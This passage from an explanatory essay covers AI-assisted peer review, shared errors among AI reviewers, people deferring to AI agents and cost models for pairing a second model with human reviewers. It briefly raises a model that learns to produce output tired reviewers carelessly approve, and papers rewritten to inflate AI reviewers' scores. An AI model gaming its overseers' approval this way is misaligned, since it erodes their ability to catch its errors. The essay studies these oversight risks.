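The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose they flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto-mode sessions out of 10,000 each. Serious harm would then have occurred in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, so auto mode would be slightly worse. A trial that assigned the mode at random and counted harm in all sessions would avoid these problems.

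### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The AAAI conference tried a more cautious arrangement for 2026, in which AI supplied an extra review and people made every decision (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 a paper.

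Authors and committee members then rated both kinds of review in 5,834 survey responses. On average, they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

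Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found a problem a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, some respondents worried that authors would start writing for the AI and that people would gradually lose their reviewing skills.

The survey was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. A popular review may also be wrong. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. Their system found 64% of them, while a model with a single prompt found 43%. The researchers did not give the same papers to human reviewers, so the test cannot show whether the system could replace one.

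### Shared mistakes

Models that review papers may share mistakes, as those that score essays do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that current AI should not write paper reviews, partly for this reason. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human reviewers' errors partly cancel out because their expertise differs, while models trained on similar data are likely to share biases.

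One reply is that accurate reviewers would also agree with one another. But on 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR, the scores in human reviews predicted acceptance better than those in AI-generated reviews, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71. This is only modest evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because the people who made the decisions had access to the reviews and may have given less weight to any that looked machine-written.

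*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study where 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Human reviewers raised most of the points that only one reviewer made, while AI reviewers tended to repeat one another. But when an AI reviewer did make a unique point, it was unusually good. This supports adding a model to a group of human reviewers more than replacing the group with several models.

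People and software can also miss the same cases. In Anthropic's test, the testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, though more careful reviewers might have caught more of the commands the check allowed.

### Less careful reviewers and lost skills

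People may check less carefully once a machine has approved a case. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often 50 professional analysts would follow an AI agent. For each of four decisions in an analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen at random. The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

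Both options were defensible, so analysts were not wrong to follow the agent, but their agreement added little independent evidence that the choice was right. A reviewer who sees a second model's approval could follow it in the same way, which is another reason to hide the approval until the reviewer has decided. If reviewers add nothing even when the approval is hidden, that is evidence against the human review rather than against the second model.

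Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI can gradually lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes because they no longer do the work themselves. Sending them only the hardest cases could make this worse, since new reviewers would have no ordinary cases to learn from. If a developer counts each approval as a success when training a model, the model may also learn to produce output that tired reviewers carelessly approve.

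Optimists expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues disagree, because judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a plan with many steps, and because agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. How quickly reviewers lose their skills is still uncertain. As *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, much of the evidence on oversight comes from controlled studies of artificial tasks.

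Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks of properties that need no judgment, as a supplement to human review. At the invented archive, the six weekly audits could also give reviewers the regular practice without AI that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

### Who answers for the decision

A second model cannot be held accountable for a decision any more than the first can. Baumann and colleagues argue that even if an AI reviewer were hard to manipulate and preserved a range of opinions, it would still be unclear who is accountable when a review fails.

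An institution can partly solve this by making the person who acts on its audits accountable for the choice of check. The dispute over Cigna's refusals suggests that this may provide more accountability than a signature from someone who did not read the case. But that person may know nothing about a particular refusal. An applicant who contests a refusal needs someone who can examine the file, and the law may require this.

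### What the second model should look for

A check can work as designed and still measure the wrong thing. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) distinguishes integrity checks from filters for scientific quality. An integrity check might test whether the citations are real or whether the authors' code reproduces their results. A quality filter might test whether the finding holds up in new data. That test sounds equally objective but is harder to interpret, because a real effect can fail to appear in a second study that was too small, and a false one can reappear if both studies share a flaw.

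A signal's usefulness also depends on the question. In a model fitted to psychology studies, Hullman found that knowing whether a result had replicated helped in judging how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not in judging whether its reported direction was right.

Hullman and Baumann's group disagree about what to require of AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues want proof that authors cannot easily manipulate the scores. When they had a model rewrite papers without adding experiments, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Hullman replies that authors will adapt to any signal that affects how their papers fare, so a system that nobody can game is unrealistic. Hullman instead wants designers to state what each signal is supposed to indicate, how it should affect the decision and when it could mislead.

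Hullman also doubts that letting people weigh the AI's warnings is a sufficient safeguard. If the designers cannot explain what a warning means, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know how much weight to give it.

This objection is weaker for an admission protocol than for a journal, because the archive checks whether a paper meets written requirements, not whether it is important or original. A second model can compare the dose in the abstract with the dose in the tables without deciding what makes good science. It would have to decide that if the archive required that "the methods are sound".

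### Three arrangements for the archive

The invented archive could rely on people only, on a machine and then people, or on a machine only, with people auditing a sample of its decisions. Boos proposes the second arrangement for journals, with each journal running the models on its own computers so that unpublished manuscripts never leave it.

The 80 unclear routine papers are a good place to try a second model. If it settled 40 of them, reviewers would save 12 hours a week. But the other 40 would probably be harder, and if they took 36 minutes each instead of 18, the saving would disappear. Avoiding 40 reviews saves 400, which is the cost of two false admissions. If the model wrongly admitted more than two of the 40, reviewers who made no errors would have cost less. The model should settle only cases where the answer is in the files, and leave vague requirements to the rule's owner.

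Suppose that two of the 100 high-consequence papers fail the protocol each week. Reviewers catch 75% of bad papers and a second model catches 80%. A false admission costs 5,000 and a review costs 10, as before. The table leaves out false refusals, audits and the small cost of running the model. When the archive uses both checks, either can stop a paper.

| Arrangement | Bad papers admitted per week | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
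|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Machine only | 0.4 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Machine then people, with independent errors | 0.1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Machine then people, if people catch nothing the machine missed | 0.4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The choice between the last three rows depends on how many of the model's misses the reviewers catch. If they catch fewer than half, the reviews cost more than they save. If knowing that a model had approved the papers lowered the reviewers' detection rate on its misses to 40%, the total would be 2,200, and the archive would do better without the reviews.

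Using human reviewers alone makes sense if the model is weak and its approval makes reviewers careless. A model that caught 20% of bad papers but lowered reviewers' catch rate on the rest from 75% to 65% would raise the share of bad papers admitted from 25% to 28%. Using reviewers alone may also be best if the model stops so many good papers that reviewers spend their time correcting it.

Relying on the model alone makes sense if it misses very few bad papers. Once it catches more than 90% of them, the rest cost less than 1,000 a week, so even perfect reviewers would cost more than they saved. By the 3 ÷ n rule, catching all of about 30 seeded bad papers would demonstrate that rate. If a false admission cost 50,000, the model would have to catch 99%, and demonstrating that would take about 300 seeded papers, again without a miss. However, real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones,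 and a single flaw in the model could affect every paper of one kind. Audits also find mistakes only after admission, which may be too late for a paper on drug doses.

The archive can measure the overlap by giving the same seeded papers to the model and the reviewers. If the model misses 20% of 40 papers, only eight will show whether reviewers catch what it misses. Even if they catch six of those eight, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 93%, which is too wide to tell whether they catch at least half. The archive can instead run the model on many more seeded papers, which costs little, and then give reviewers mainly the ones the model missed.

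Until it has those results, the archive should keep a reviewer on every high-consequence paper and use the second model as an extra check, hiding its findings until the reviewer has decided. Clear, routine papers can continue to be admitted with only automated checks and audits.
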